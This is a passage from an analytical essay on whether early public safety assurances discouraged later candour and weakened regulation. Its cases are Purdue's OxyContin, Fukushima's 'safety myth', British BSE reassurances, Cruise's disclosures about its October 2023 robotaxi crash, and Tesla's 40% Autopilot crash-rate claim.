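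An exchange from May 1997 comes closer to direct evidence. Purdue staff knew that many doctors wrongly thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine. They decided to do nothing that might correct the mistake, and their stated reason was that a correction would affect the drug's "unique position" in doctors' minds. They were protecting a favourable belief, but the documents do not show that it came from anything Purdue had promised.

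Purdue's files offer some support for each of the theories of silence discussed earlier. Some studies are missing, as Wagner would expect. Reder testified that he knew of no study comparing the abuse potential of OxyContin with that of ordinary oxycodone. He explained that the law already classed both in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled group of drugs that doctors may prescribe. Staff evidently understood some results that were not published, as in Dye's model, and a published summary was optimistic, as Staw might predict. The company's incentives may also have changed once the label carried the sentence. A good result from a new study would have added little to what representatives could already say, while a bad one could have forced them to drop the claim. No document in the case gives this as Purdue's reason, so this is an inference.

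Purdue Pharma and federal prosecutors also disagreed about how early the executives knew of widespread abuse. Purdue dates its knowledge to February 2000, when a federal prosecutor in Maine raised the alarm. According to *JUST UNSEALED* (Posner, 2020), federal prosecutors concluded in a confidential memorandum of October 2006 that senior executives had known within months of the 1996 launch. The prosecutors had found 117 internal notes by sales representatives from 1997 to 1999 containing the words "street value", "crush" or "snort" (Advisory Board, 2018). That number is hard to judge without knowing how many notes the representatives wrote. In early 1999 Howard Udell, Purdue's top lawyer, wrote in an email that the company had "picked up references to abuse of our opioid products on the internet". The prosecutors recommended felony charges against executives, but their superiors did not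 bring them, and no jury heard the evidence.

### The warnings of 2001 and the label of 2013

By April 2001, Purdue's representatives had been telling doctors for five years that OxyContin was different from other opioids. At a meeting that month, an FDA reviewer told the company that the drug's label described the intended patients too broadly and that a boxed warning, the agency's strongest kind, might be appropriate. According to minutes obtained by Marketplace, Purdue was willing to revise the label but wanted the FDA to make the same demands of other opioids, because it feared that OxyContin would otherwise be perceived as different.

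The new label followed in July, without the sentence about delayed absorption. Its boxed warning stated that the drug's abuse liability was similar to morphine's and that broken, chewed or crushed tablets could release a fatal dose. Reder signed Purdue Pharma's *Important Drug Warning* (2001), the letter that told doctors about the changes and described them as voluntary.

The revision left other reassurances in place. The old label had described addiction among patients properly treated with opioids as "very rare". The new label said that no data could establish the true rate, but also that addiction "has been reported to be rare". Egilman, Collins and colleagues call these statements contradictory. Egilman and Collins had both consulted on opioid litigation, but the wording they quote can be checked against the label. In its budget plan for 2002, Purdue treated the revised label as a sales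 opportunity because it read the label as covering any patient with persistent moderate to severe pain. In January 2003 the FDA sent Purdue a warning letter about further illegal promotion, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group.

The FDA acted within about a year and a half of receiving the first reports of widespread abuse, which Jenkins dated to around 2000. The longer delay came before those reports, when the agency did not expect a problem and required no study to test that expectation. This is fairly good evidence that a shared belief in the tablet's safety weakened oversight. It is poorer evidence that Purdue's early claim did so, because the agency's stated reasons were a pharmacological theory and MS Contin's record, not Purdue's word. Purdue may still have influenced the agency in unrecorded conversations.

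The FDA's handling of a later version of the drug shows what it could have asked for with the original. In April 2010 the agency approved a reformulated OxyContin that was harder to crush and turned into a thick gel in water. This time the label initially made no claim about deterring abuse, and the FDA ordered Purdue to study whether abuse in the community fell. The FDA (2013) allowed such a claim three years later, after laboratory tests and a clinical study. The new label described the tablet's properties as "expected" to make injection difficult and to reduce snorting, and warned that people could still abuse the drug by injecting, snorting or swallowing it.

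The 27 recreational opioid users who completed the clinical study snorted each preparation without knowing which it was. They rated how much they liked the drug and whether they would take it again on scales from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

| What they snorted | Average peak liking | Would take it again |
|---|---|---|
| New tablet, finely crushed | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| Original tablet, finely crushed | 94.0 | 89.6 |
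| Plain oxycodone powder | 89.3 | 86.6 |

These users generally liked the new tablet less than the old one, as Purdue had hoped, but more than four in ten liked it at least as much. The study was also, in effect, a late test of the 1995 sentence, at least for crushed tablets. People liked the crushed original about as much as pure oxycodone, so the slow-release design gave no apparent protection once a tablet was crushed.

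The study took less than three months, so Purdue could have obtained relevant evidence fairly quickly, unlike a carmaker making a claim about deaths. The basic method was available in 1995, since the alprazolam paper on Purdue's list had compared slow and fast versions of a drug by asking volunteers how they felt. But the contrast between the two labels can't show how an early claim affects later regulation, because by 2013 Purdue had pleaded guilty to a felony and thousands of people had died, either of which would make an agency stricter.

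The better-supported claim was also worth more to Purdue. Alongside the new label, the FDA announced that it would not approve generic copies of the original tablet because that version's risks now outweighed its benefits. Requiring evidence can still leave companies with a reason to make safety claims, and here it gave Purdue a reason to do the research.

### Guilty pleas and settlements

In May 2007 Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser offence that required no proof that they had known about the misbranding. The company and the executives agreed to pay a total of $634,515,475, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). The company's share was $600 million, about 21% of the $2.8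 billion it had received from OxyContin sales between 1996 and June 2001.

Patients who sued usually lost because they could not prove causation. Judge James Jones listed several such cases when he accepted the pleas in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*. In a Texas case, the doctor testified that an adequate warning would not have changed his decision to prescribe the drug. He had an interest in defending his prescription, but the plaintiffs could not show what he would have done with an adequate warning. Courts, like historians, cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. Prosecutors avoided this problem because a false statement can be criminal misbranding whether or not anyone can trace an injury to it.

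Purdue made further false safety claims after the plea. In November 2020 it pleaded guilty to three more felonies, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* dates the first of them from May 2007, the month of the earlier plea. Until at least March 2017 the company made a false claim about its safety procedures, telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it ran an effective programme against diversion, the leakage of its drugs to the black market, while it marketed opioids to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diversion. The other two felonies concerned kickbacks. None of the three concerned the 1995 sentence, so the larger penalty did not punish the 1995 claim, although people often confuse the two cases.

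Purdue Pharma's 2020 settlement included $8.3 billion in fines, forfeitures and civil claims. The federal government agreed to collect only $225 million so that more would go to states, local governments and others suing the company, according to Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. Federal judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed the criminal sentence on 28 April 2026. The bankruptcy plan took effect on 1 May, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026). Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, are to pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. Most individual victims who qualify can expect $8,000 to $16,000.

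Purdue has been replaced by a new company, Knoa Pharma, which has a board appointed by the states and a mission to combat the opioid crisis. The settlement also requires the release of millions of internal Purdue documents, which could allow a much better test of the disclosure effect. MS Contin was also a Purdue drug, but Egilman and colleagues note that its label warned that repeated use could cause dependence. If Purdue passed on bad news about MS Contin more readily than similar news about OxyContin, the difference would be hard to explain by the company's general character.

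### When the regulator shares the claim

The FDA's approval gave Purdue a legal defence that Grünenthal never had. In May 2019 a North Dakota judge dismissed the state's lawsuit over Purdue's marketing. The court held that federal law overrode the state's claims because the disputed statements were consistent with the FDA-approved label, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Recent North Dakota decision holds failure to warn claims against opioid manufacturers* (2019). The Associated Press (2019) reported that the judge also reasoned that Purdue could not control how doctors and patients used the drug, and that the state said it would appeal. In a similar state case, a county judge let the lawsuit go ahead despite this defence, according to Neural IT, a legal services firm.

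Authorities could also use the label against Purdue. The 2007 prosecution succeeded because sales representatives had made claims that went beyond the label, and a state settlement described in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Files Judgment with Purdue Pharma over Marketing of OxyContin* required Purdue to keep its promotion consistent with the package insert. In both cases, the label was the standard for judging whether promotion was truthful. That standard works well if the label is sound, but if the label contains a premature claim, a company can repeat it and still follow the rules.

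A regulator that shares a company's claim also has a reason to defend it. The same problem arises with the American road safety agency's endorsement of Tesla's crash figures. The FDA was still able to drop the sentence in 2001. But Jenkins used part of his testimony the following year to defend the original decision, and an agency explaining why its own mistake was reasonable is not well placed to ask whether the company misled it.

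None of these records measures the effect on trust. Virginia's attorney general said in 2007 that Purdue's crime had damaged the drug industry's reputation, but gave no measurement. Doctors' prescribing suggests otherwise. American prescriptions for extended-release opioids rose from 9.3 million in 2002 to 22.9 million in 2009, a period that began after the boxed warning and included Purdue's first guilty plea. Doctors may have lost trust in Purdue but still trusted this type of drug, or they may never have heard of the plea.

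President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962 after she had refused to accept a company's assurance. At the sentencing in 2026, Mulvihill reports, Judge Arleo harshly criticized the federal government for approving OxyContin and missing the signs of abuse. The contrast between the two regulators' reputations is suggestive, and it fits the experiments on confident announcements. But Kelsey's refusal also spared the United States most of the harm that thalidomide did elsewhere, while opioids have contributed to hundreds of thousands of American deaths. That difference alone could account for the medal and the rebuke.

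## Public inquiries into nuclear power in Japan and beef in Britain

Public inquiries can examine why an organisation kept quiet about a danger, which most other evidence cannot show. Inquiries can question the people who made the decision and compare their answers with what those people wrote at the time. They also have less reason than the lawyers who sued Purdue to select only damaging documents. But governments usually set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiries, like famous drug cases, leave out the safety claims that held up. Witnesses also know the outcome when they testify, and may want to protect their reputations or their position in court cases.

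On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactor cores melted. Four Japanese inquiries reported the following year. The one set up by parliament interviewed 1,167 people and could use parliament's powers to obtain documents (NAIIC, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, 2012). It needed those powers to get documents from the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which had failed to respond to several requests. The commission found that NISA had told power companies they did not need to plan for a plant losing all power, and had then asked them to write the report explaining why.

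### The "safety myth"

The "safety myth" was the belief that a severe nuclear accident could not happen in Japan. Lukner and Sakaki (2013), in *Lessons From Fukushima*, compare the four inquiries and find that the one run by a private foundation gives the fullest history of the myth. It traced the myth to the government's promotion of nuclear power from the 1950s. Officials and power companies needed towns that would accept reactors, so they talked about safety and left out the risks. They dismissed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as irrelevant, saying Japan had better technology. After that, adding a precaution raised the awkward question of why a safe plant needed it. The foundation's inquiry concluded that the authorities had avoided evacuation drills for fear of worrying people.

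TEPCO later reported the same reasoning among its own staff. In *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012), a company task force admitted that staff had thought it would be hard to call the plant "completely safe" if they accepted that it needed measures against severe accidents. Emergency training had been "merely formal" because the company assumed such accidents would not occur. *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) adds that the division designing the plant's facilities thought that admitting a need for tsunami defences would imply the plant was currently unsafe.

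TEPCO's public relations script started from the premise that nuclear power was dangerous and therefore had to be controlled. But the company chose not to volunteer specific risks, so the public heard only about the controls. In 2001, the power industry was trying to bring a million visitors to its plants, and TEPCO used staff from other departments to help. After the Fukushima accident, some of them said they regretted telling people that nuclear power was "absolutely safe".

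These admissions resemble the incriminating memo that would support the disclosure effect, except that TEPCO wrote them after the accident. *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama's chapter in a review published ten years after the accident, reports that some departments fiercely opposed the 2013 plan because it might hurt former executives in court. That opposition makes the admissions more believable. But it is easier to admit to a fear of alarming the public than to a decision by named managers to postpone tsunami defences, and the plan left out important details of that decision.

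### Emergency zones in 2006

Letters and emails from 2006 are better evidence because their writers did not know an accident would follow. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that oversaw nuclear regulation, was considering larger emergency zones around power plants, in line with international standards, and NISA asked it to stop. According to *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents*, NISA argued in an April 2006 letter that the discussion "could cause confusion in society" and make people more anxious about nuclear safety. The Japan Times' *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012) attributes the commission's failure to enlarge the zones to NISA's repeated complaints.

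NAIIC found that the commission was worried about how residents would react to extra protection "after being repeatedly assured of the safety of nuclear power". The commission also feared that the residents' concern would spread to a plan to use plutonium fuel in reactors.

This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence for the regulatory effect. Officials held back a precaution partly to avoid unsettling people they had reassured. But NISA also mentioned in its letter that the government might have to spend more, and the agency maintained that Japan's existing arrangements had no particular problem.

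When the accident happened, the government widened the evacuation zone from 3 kilometres to 10 and then 20 within about a day. Some residents had to move several times, and 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications of the evacuation. Larger planning zones might have helped, but only if officials had also taken the drills seriously, and NAIIC concluded that the national drills had become cosmetic.

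### The 15.7-metre wave

In July 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO had just revised the largest tsunami it expected at the plant to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, using a method that assumed no large tsunami would start off Fukushima. In spring 2008 a contractor used the warning to recalculate the height and got up to 15.7 metres, while the main site stood only 10 metres above the sea.

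TEPCO's civil engineers began to study a seawall and a breakwater. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to leave the design height unchanged until the society answered. Okuyama draws on later court testimony that was not public when the inquiries reported. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, regarded the decision as "buying time".

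The following year the engineers proposed a team drawn from several departments. A manager in another group objected that equipment makers could not be expected to design defences for a wave of unknown height. The height was unknown only because TEPCO had postponed deciding it. The company set up a working group in August 2010. On 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked education ministry officials to change the wording of a draft report on past giant tsunamis. The tsunami of 11 March flooded the site to a level of about 14 metres.

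Earlier promises do not seem to have been the main reason for postponing the tsunami defences. A senior manager told prosecutors that the estimate of 15.7 metres had felt unrealistic, but admitted he had no particular scientific grounds for rejecting it. A flood embankment would have cost tens of billions of yen. The civil engineers also had little influence over the nuclear specialists who ran the division, and Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet managers in the smoking room.

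The safety myth better explains why TEPCO kept the estimate from the public. An official whose job was to represent residents' point of view attended the internal discussions in June 2008, but the company announced nothing. TEPCO later admitted it had feared that towns would demand perfect protection and that its reactors would have to stay shut until that protection was built.

That fear may also have ruled out cheaper defences. Waterproof battery rooms and spare power supplies might have reduced the damage even if a wave came over the wall, but staff assumed that only complete protection would satisfy local people and regulators. A company that has promised absolute safety may find a partial improvement harder to explain than no improvement. TEPCO's engineers had also not thought much beyond keeping the water out, so the promise was at most one reason for the lack of these defences.

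### Where the inquiries disagree

The Cabinet's inquiry interviewed 772 people, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). However, it had no legal power to make anyone cooperate.

| Inquiry | Access | Why Japan was unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | More than 300 interviews, but TEPCO's top executives refused to take part | A safety myth built up over decades, and regulators with too little money and expertise |
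| TEPCO's first inquiry | About 600 employees and the company's own records | Nobody could have anticipated so large a tsunami |
| Parliament | 1,167 people, with power to obtain documents | Collusion between the company, its regulators and the government |
| Cabinet | 772 people, with an instruction to cooperate | Poor preparation by TEPCO and NISA, and a "myth of safety" whose origin it did not explain |

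The private foundation put the most weight on the safety myth but had the least access to TEPCO. Parliament's commission, which had the strongest powers, did not use the term, Lukner and Sakaki note. It referred instead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the agency meant to supervise it. But it also concluded that regulators were reluctant to make new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe. Capture and the safety myth could therefore have worked together, with companies resisting new rules and regulators already committed to a belief that made those rules seem unnecessary.

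TEPCO's first inquiry differed most from the others. The Cabinet Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* criticised the company for leaving contradictions between employees' statements and physical evidence unresolved. TEPCO abandoned much of its defence after public criticism. Parliament's commission disagreed with the other three inquiries about whether the earthquake might have damaged the first reactor before the tsunami arrived, and suspected TEPCO of blaming the tsunami, the less predictable of the two events.

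The courts judged TEPCO's managers more leniently than most of the inquiries did. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of professional negligence because it did not accept that they could have predicted the tsunami. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants. A criminal conviction requires proof of individual guilt, so these verdicts do not settle whether the company should have warned people about an uncertain risk.

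### Cost, lawsuits and the fear of closure

TEPCO had strong reasons to avoid new safety measures even without the safety myth. Managers saw safety spending as a burden and the plants' operating rate as a priority. They also knew that disclosing problems could lead to shutdowns. In 2002 TEPCO admitted concealing problems in its inspection records, and by April 2003 all of its reactors were shut for checks.

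After that scandal TEPCO announced every fault, however minor, but not estimates of possible accidents. General secretiveness doesn't explain this difference well. The safety myth might, since a leaking pipe is easier to reconcile with the belief that a plant is safe than a wave that could destroy it. Or the company may simply have been following its disclosure guidelines, which covered only actual faults.

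Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from the disclosure effect. Opponents of nuclear power had gone to court to cancel reactor permits, and the industry feared that accepting a legal duty to prepare for severe accidents would help these opponents in court. In its 1966 permit application for Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had told the government that its safety equipment would work reliably in an accident. Admitting later that the equipment might fail would have weakened its legal position. Fear of litigation is usually an alternative explanation to the disclosure effect, but here it may have been one way an early claim discouraged candour.

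Tokai Daini, a plant further down the coast, offers a rough comparison because its operator belonged to the same industry and had the same regulators. After the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. Enough of the pumps survived in 2011 to keep the reactor cool, although parliament's commission attributed the plant's escape to luck. The safety myth evidently did not prevent every improvement. The company may have found it easier to act because the estimate was already public and acting on it revealed little, but the wall was also a much smaller job than the one TEPCO faced.

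### A new regulator and a new myth

Japan replaced NISA, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new regulator opened in September 2012 and brought in stricter requirements for power reactors in July 2013, according to its *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013). It also made measures against severe accidents compulsory, which companies had until then adopted voluntarily.

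Japan had 54 power reactors before the accident. All of them were idle for a time in 2012 and again from September 2013 until August 2015, when the first reactor restarted under the new rules. Fifteen had restarted by early 2026, including one at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company's first since the accident. In 2024 the regulator rejected an application for the first time. It was for a reactor at Tsuruga that might stand above an active fault.

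The accident alone could have led to stricter rules, regardless of earlier promises. The inquiries' findings about the safety myth probably influenced the new regulator's conduct more than its rules. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, wanted all discussions with power companies held in public because private meetings would look suspicious. When the regulator cleared the first plant under the new rules in 2014, he said that it met the standards but declined to call it safe.

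In *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion of the ten-year review, Suzuki warns that a new safety myth is forming anyway. He compares the new rules to homework because the regulator sets requirements, companies meet them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. Companies then have little incentive to go further, and nobody may be looking for dangers the regulator has missed. Suzuki would prefer the regulator to set goals, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let companies propose how to meet them.

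The warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Some of it comes from interviews with power company executives, who would benefit from more flexible rules, and some from a former American regulator who thought Japan's requirements were "killing the industry". Suzuki also wants the regulator to talk to companies more freely, which could bring back the private bargaining that parliament's commission condemned. Polls show that support for restarting reactors has recovered, but they don't show whether people now think an accident is impossible.

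### British beef

In Britain the government was the main source of reassurance about beef. Its vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

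In the years between, ministers and officials repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. That month the government's chief medical officer said that everyone could eat beef safely.

The public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", because ministers and officials had sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote and wanted to prevent a panic. It still called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. In 1989 a scientific working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood had judged the risk remote but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. Officials kept citing its conclusion as settled science.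 The warning dropped out as other people repeated the claim, as did the word "believed" on the OxyContin label.

The sequence of events gives only limited support to the disclosure effect. Government vets restricted information about the new disease, BSE, in the first half of 1987, before the main campaign of reassurance, so the campaign cannot have caused their secrecy. Reassurance also did not stop the government from making rules. In 1988 the government banned the cattle feed thought to spread BSE, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food.

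The evidence is stronger on how well people followed those rules. The inquiry found that ministers had played down how much the 1989 ban mattered for human health, and that a widespread belief that beef was safe had made officials less rigorous about such measures. In 1995, inspectors making unannounced visits found slaughterhouses leaving pieces of spinal cord, one of the banned tissues, attached to carcasses. A regulator can therefore weaken its own sensible rule by telling people that the danger is negligible.

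Phillips and his colleagues also concluded that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and that government statements about risk lost credibility. They did not measure how much of that loss came from the reassurances and how much from the deaths.

The British government reassured the public about beef but did not sell it, so a manufacturer's fear of product liability cannot explain the reassurances, though ministers did worry about farmers and exports. The effects on disclosure are also hard to separate from the effects on regulation, because the agriculture ministry supported the industry, assessed the danger and wrote many of the rules. When the government lost credibility, people lost trust in the same officials who would have to warn them about the next disease.

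The Food Standards Agency, created to put consumers first, opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips report. The incoming Labour government had planned it since 1997 in response to both BSE and a deadly outbreak of E. coli food poisoning in Scotland. The agency can publish the advice it gives ministers. When scientists later asked whether BSE might have reached sheep, it told the public that the risk was theoretical and that nobody had found the disease in the national flock. It neither claimed that the risk was zero nor advised people to stop eating lamb.

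## Crash investigations and safety statistics on automated cars

Automated cars leave unusually precise records of their failures. Robotaxis record video of their crashes, and company staff discuss the crashes in time-stamped messages, so investigators can often work out who knew what and when, to the minute. The company also records how many miles its fleet drives, a figure outsiders need to check claims that the cars are safer than human drivers. Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have all made that claim, but their evidence for it differs greatly.

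### What Cruise had promised

In April 2023 Cruise published figures for its first million miles without a driver. It reported that, compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars were the main cause of 92% fewer collisions and had 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. In July it bought full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers". *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, an essay by Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, quotes the company's safety page from that June, including the line "Safety never takes a backseat".

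A million miles is enough to learn something about minor collisions but very little about serious ones. Cruise later said that the crash of 2 October 2023 was the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles. That sounds impressive, but the human benchmark that Waymo uses for its own cities implies about 0.34 crashes with an injured pedestrian per million miles, or 1.7 in five million. If such crashes happen independently, the chance that human drivers would have had no more than one is

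e^(−1.7) × (1 + 1.7) ≈ 0.49.

Ordinary drivers would therefore have matched Cruise's record about half the time. The comparison is rough because Waymo's benchmark covers several cities and Cruise's five million miles included some with a safety driver.

Regulators were already divided about Cruise. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, let the company charge for driverless trips throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. Eight days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars themselves, asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its robotaxis collided with a fire engine.

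### The crash and the next morning

At about 9.29 pm on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour.

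Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm was investigating its own clients, interviewed no regulators, and left engineers to assess whether the cars were safe. But the report quotes many messages that embarrass Cruise, so its chronology is easier to trust than its conclusions about motive.

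Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters stating that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know that this was false. At 3.45 am an engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved again after the impact. By about seven, the senior leaders had discussed the fact that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but they left the company's public statement unchanged. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop well into the afternoon, and several news outlets published versions of that claim.

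What Cruise disclosed on 3 October depended heavily on the audience.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What it said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second video that ended at the impact | Nothing; it said the car had stopped immediately |
| Mayor's office, morning | The full video, over a poor connection | Nothing |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, 10.30 am | The full video, which kept freezing; Cruise sent a copy at 1.40 pm | Nothing |
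| DMV, 11.30 am | Disputed: most Cruise staff recall the full video with glitches, while the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Nothing |
| CPUC, about 12.30 pm | No video; Cruise says it offered one, and the CPUC's analyst says it did not | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3.30 pm | The full video, several times, without glitches | Confirmed it when officials asked |

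The full video lasted 45 seconds and showed the dragging. An engineer played it, or tried to, from his home computer while his colleagues waited for questions, an approach they called letting the video "speak for itself". During the NHTSA meeting, he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and did not restart it. The team had prepared an answer about the car's second movement, which a company lawyer had described that morning as the "biggest issue candidly". Quinn Emanuel also heard second-hand accounts that an employee said after the DMV meeting that Cruise was lucky the officials had not asked.

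Cruise's first two written reports also omitted that the car had dragged the woman. Federal rules required the company to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the first report. A week later, Cruise repeated the same account in the second report and stated that there were no updates. It disclosed the dragging only in the third report, in early November, after General Motors had urged it to.

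### Did the earlier claims matter?

The investigation Cruise commissioned blames poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also describes leaders fixated on correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. It does not blame the advertisements or slogans, which nobody had asked the lawyers to consider.

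An interviewee recalled that the leaders kept the original statement because "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". This comes close to the disclosure effect, since an early assurance made it harder to tell the truth later, but the statement was about six hours old and concerned a single crash. If the leaders were this reluctant to correct a press release, they might have been more reluctant to correct months of advertising, though nobody in the report says so. They also had other reasons. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories and wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

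Cruise's fixation on the Nissan also has an innocent explanation. The early stories were wrong, any company would want to correct them, and Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time. Cruise may have been especially keen to publicise a crash that a human had started because it had just advertised its cars by calling humans terrible drivers, but this is a guess about motive. Its messages about being "under siege" fit either explanation.

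Cruise's belief in its own safety record did affect one decision. On the afternoon of 3 October, engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they could fix the software. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Like the British officials who reassured the public about beef, they seem to have believed what the company told the public, though they might have believed it just as firmly if Cruise had never advertised.

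Cruise's earlier safety claims don't easily explain why its account of the crash differed between audiences. It had made the same claims before every meeting, yet it gave city officials straight answers within a day of the crash and did not do the same for the DMV. The quality of the internet connection and whether anyone asked questions explain that difference better. Cruise gave reporters the least accurate account. It may have been protecting what it had told the public, but it may also have been candid only where it thought the law required it. A better test would compare the cars' logs with the crash reports Cruise filed before and after its 2023 publicity campaign, to see whether it began to leave more out.

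### The suspension, the fines and General Motors' exit

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the car's behaviour after the impact and the company's failure to disclose that behaviour, which the department had learned about from another agency. Either ground might have been enough, so it is unclear from the order whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been candid. Cruise certainly lost goodwill by failing to disclose. A highway patrol official who still believed in the technology told a Cruise executive that the officials at the meeting felt they had been "punked". The California State Assembly later recorded that Cruise had lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

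Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce. Three authorities then imposed penalties:

- In June 2024 the CPUC approved a settlement of $112,500, up from the $75,000 that Cruise had first offered.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.
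- In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise's admission to prosecutors is harsher than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. All three penalties, totaling about $2.1 million, were for what Cruise told the authorities after the crash, not for its earlier safety claims.

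General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The suspension probably contributed to the decision, because Cruise had spent the previous year without a driverless service while Waymo grew. But Cruise was losing billions, so GM might have stopped funding it even if it had hidden nothing.

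### Tesla's 40% figure

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but needs constant supervision, drove under a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and concluded in January 2017 that the driver had been inattentive and that the technology was not to blame. Its report also contained a short analysis of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Using Tesla's own records, the agency found that crashes in which airbags inflated fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles after Autosteer was installed, a drop of almost 40%.

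The claim grew stronger as Tesla repeated it. Elon Musk, the chief executive, first tweeted that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40% "after Autosteer installation", a phrase that describes the order of events. In March 2018, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a concrete barrier in California and killed its driver, the company wrote that the US government had found Autopilot "to reduce crash rates by as much as 40%". Tesla had turned a before-and-after comparison into a causal claim and credited it to the government.

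R. A. Whitfield, a statistician who runs a small consultancy, doubted the figure and asked NHTSA for the data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *An agency hid Tesla crash data for nearly two years*, the agency released it in November 2018, only after he sued. In February 2019 he reported that, for most of the cars, the agency had counted crashes from before Autosteer was installed without any record of the miles driven in that period.

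A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles before Autosteer and 100 million after, with 100 airbag crashes in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles throughout, so Autosteer has made no difference. Now delete the records of 40 million of the earlier miles but keep all the crashes:

| | Crashes | Recorded miles | Apparent rate per million miles |
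|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 100 | 60 million | 1.67 |
| After Autosteer | 100 | 100 million | 1.00 |

The crash rate seems to have fallen by 40%. In general, if the true rate r stays the same and a share m of the earlier miles is missing, the apparent earlier rate is r/(1 − m), and the apparent fall is

1 − r ÷ [r/(1 − m)] = m.

Missing records alone can therefore produce a safety benefit of any size.

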